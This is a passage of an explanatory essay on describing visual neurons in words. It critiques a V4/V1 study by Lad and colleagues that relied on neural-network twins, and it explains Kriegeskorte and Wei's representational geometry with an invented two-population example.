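The gap between the summaries and the random photographs is large, so the words carry information about the neurons. But the thresholds are easier to meet than they may sound, since five per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, whereas each summary came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the same tail of the distribution doesn't mean matching the original images. Only the best image for each neuron counted, so the rest could have evoked ordinary responses.

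The test doesn't measure the middle of the range either. A summary can lead to a very effective image without helping to predict how the neuron responds to a typical photograph. The summaries also listed what each neuron ignores, but the score didn't depend on whether those lists were correct. For the eye-preferring neuron, the generated images didn't capture its tolerance of different background colours.

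The larger weakness is that Lad and colleagues used the twin both to choose the images for the summary and to score the generated images, which they never showed to a monkey. If the twin overestimates a neuron's response to eye-like shapes, the summary will mention eyes, the generated images will contain eyes, and the twin will give them high scores. The random photographs don't rule this out, because they share no particular feature that the twin overrates. Lad and colleagues raise a related concern, that the captioning model, the generator and the V4 twin all learned from photographs like those in the ranking. They note in the twins' defense that they kept only well-predicted neurons and that others had tested similar twins in living animals.

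They offer two explanations for the weak result on V1 suppression. Many unrelated patterns might suppress a V1 neuron, so one summary would miss most of them. Words may also be too coarse to specify an exact orientation or stripe width. Karantzas and colleagues found shared structure in most V1 neurons' least exciting images, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

Lad and colleagues also checked whether neurons with similar activity had similar summaries. Similarity in activity correlated with similarity in summaries at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, far above chance. When they compared the preferred images instead of the summaries, the correlations rose to 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1. Summarizing a neuron's preferences in a paragraph therefore loses part of what distinguishes it from other neurons, especially in V1.

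### Why one neuron's description can't settle what the population encodes

Even a perfect description of one neuron would leave open what the animal could learn from the population it belongs to. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain why. Treat the mean responses of n neurons to a stimulus as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The distance between the points for two stimuli is

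d(s₁, s₂) = √Σ(fᵢ(s₁) − fᵢ(s₂))²,

where fᵢ is the tuning function of neuron i. The full set of distances is the population's representational geometry. If every neuron has independent Gaussian noise of the same size for every stimulus, these distances determine how well an ideal observer can tell any two stimuli apart.

Different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances, because rotating all the points together does not change the distances between them. The table gives mean responses, in spikes per second, for two invented populations of two neurons each.

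| | Image A | Image B | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, first neuron | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Population 1, second neuron | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Population 2, first neuron | 22 | 26 | 10 |
| Population 2, second neuron | 4 | 32 | 20 |

In both populations, A and B are 28 units apart, and each is 20 units from the blank screen. An ideal observer could distinguish A from the blank screen equally well with either population. Yet a list of optimal stimuli would describe population 1 as one neuron for A and one for B, and population 2 as two neurons for B, which makes population 2 seem to carry no information about A.

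A full account of a single neuron doesn't fix this. Population 2 easily separates A and B because A suppresses its second neuron and B excites it. The first neuron responds almost equally to both, so its tuning alone might suggest that the population confuses them. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe each neuron's tuning as a projection of the whole pattern onto one axis, much as a shadow shows an object from one side.

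The equality in this example depends on the noise. With Poisson noise, population 2 would distinguish A from the blank screen somewhat better than population 1, partly because the suppressed neuron fires so little that its spike count hardly varies. Kriegeskorte and Wei say that the general problem of noise that changes with the stimulus is unresolved.

The distances between responses also describe both fine and coarse discrimination. With uniform noise, Fisher information depends only on the distances between responses to neighbouring stimuli, while the geometry covers every pair. In an evenly spread population of neurons like the narrow invented V1 neuron, with a width of 10°, the responses to two gratings 30° apart are already 95 per cent as far apart as the responses to two gratings at right angles. In a population like the broad neuron, with a width of 30°, they are 53 per cent as far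 apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the first kind of code a "splitter" and the second a "lumper", though the two populations could have exactly the same optimal stimuli.

The complete set of tuning curves, together with the noise, determines the geometry, so describing neurons one at a time is still useful. The geometry doesn't show how the information is divided among the neurons. In population 1, a cell that received input from only the first neuron could signal whether A was present, but no single neuron in population 2 separates A from both B and the blank screen as clearly.
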